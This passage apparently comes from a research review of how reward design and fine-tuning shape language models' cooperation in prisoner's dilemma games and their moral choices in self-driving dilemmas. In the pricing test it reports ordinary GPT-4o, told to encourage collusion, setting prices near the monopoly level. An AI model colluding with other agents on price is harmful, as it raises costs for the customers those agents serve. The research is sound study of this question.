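| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together | To cooperate |
| Selfish and deontological | The model's own points, minus the same penalty | To cooperate about half the time, and to avoid defecting after the partner had cooperated |

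The selfish model did not learn to cooperate, although cooperation earns more against tit-for-tat over many rounds. The training probably credited each move only with the points from that round, which makes defection look better.

The combined reward favours copying the partner's last move. After the partner cooperates, defecting gains 1 point in the game but incurs a penalty of 3, so the model does better by cooperating. After the partner defects, defecting still gains 1 point and incurs no penalty. The model's even mixture of cooperation and defection might therefore be a sensible response to the reward.

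The deontological model's reward did not penalize either cooperating or defecting after a partner defected, yet during training the model came to prefer cooperation in that case too. Every model was also asked which action would achieve the highest possible score in points, so the moral rewards changed the model's choices despite a prompt about maximizing points.

Tennant and colleagues also trained some models with a selfish reward for 500 episodes, then switched to a moral reward for another 500. These models cooperated less during training than models given moral rewards throughout, but behaved similarly in later tests. In this small model, changing the reward could largely reverse learned defection.

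The later tests used new action labels, four other games and a partner that moved at random. The deontological models still almost never defected after the partner had cooperated, and mostly defected after it had defected. They may have learned the norm, but a model that just copied its partner's last label would do the same.

The utilitarian models kept cooperating in almost every situation, even in a game where both players had to defect to earn the highest total. They had evidently learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total. They might even have been choosing the lower-numbered label, since "action1" meant cooperation in training and "action3" did in the tests. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the original labels, the models' behaviour changed, so the labels had some influence.

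In both papers, training on a player's own points led to defection, and training on the players' combined points led to cooperation that did not adapt well to the partner or the game. The agents that responded best to both cooperators and defectors had learned from rules that made their treatment of a partner depend on what had happened earlier.

### Learning from examples of selfish and moral choices

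A model can also learn a strategy without receiving any reward. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* used supervised fine-tuning to make two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers wrote two formulas for what a player values, calculated the best choices in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and trained GPT-4o on small sets of these choices and the reasoning behind them.

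One formula describes a player who cares only about its own payoff. The other describes a player who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way, an idea from Immanuel Kant. In the games, the fine-tuned versions followed their formulas more consistently than ordinary GPT-4o did.

The researchers then tested whether these habits carried over to new situations. In one, two sellers repeatedly set prices. The table compares their prices with the competitive price, defined as the Nash equilibrium price.

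| Version | Prompt that encouraged collusion | Prompt that encouraged competition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4o | Close to the monopoly price | Slightly above the competitive level |
| Self-interested | Moderately above the competitive level | At the competitive level |
| Moral | Above the competitive level, but the lowest of the three | Well below the competitive level |

When sellers cooperate on price, their customers pay more. Ordinary GPT-4o, which cooperated more than people in the prisoner's dilemma, also set the highest prices under both prompts. So a model's willingness to cooperate with other agents isn't always good for the people those agents serve.

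The moral version's formula does not obviously explain its low prices. Two sellers who charge the same price earn the most at the monopoly price, so a seller who asked "what if we both did this?" and counted only profits would charge more. The examples may have taught GPT-4o a broader idea of fairness that included the customers.

Another test used dilemmas about self-driving cars. Both fine-tuned versions said a car should save the larger number of people. The self-interested version said it was less willing to buy such a car if its own family would be at risk, while the moral version did not change its answer. Ordinary GPT-4o consistently put other people ahead of itself. The researchers suggest this may come from training the model to be helpful and harmless, but they did not test that explanation.
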